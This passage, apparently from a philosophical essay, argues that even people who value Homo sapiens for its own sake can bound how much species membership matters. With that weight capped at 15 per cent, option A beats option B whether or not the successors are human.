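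People who value *Homo sapiens* for its own sake cannot set identity aside so easily, because they care whether the successors belong to our species as well as what they inherit. But they can limit how much species membership matters. If the successors would be as good as us in every other way, and species membership accounts for at most 15 per cent of the future's value, k is at most 0.15. B would then save at most 0.75 points, so A is better whether or not the successors are human.
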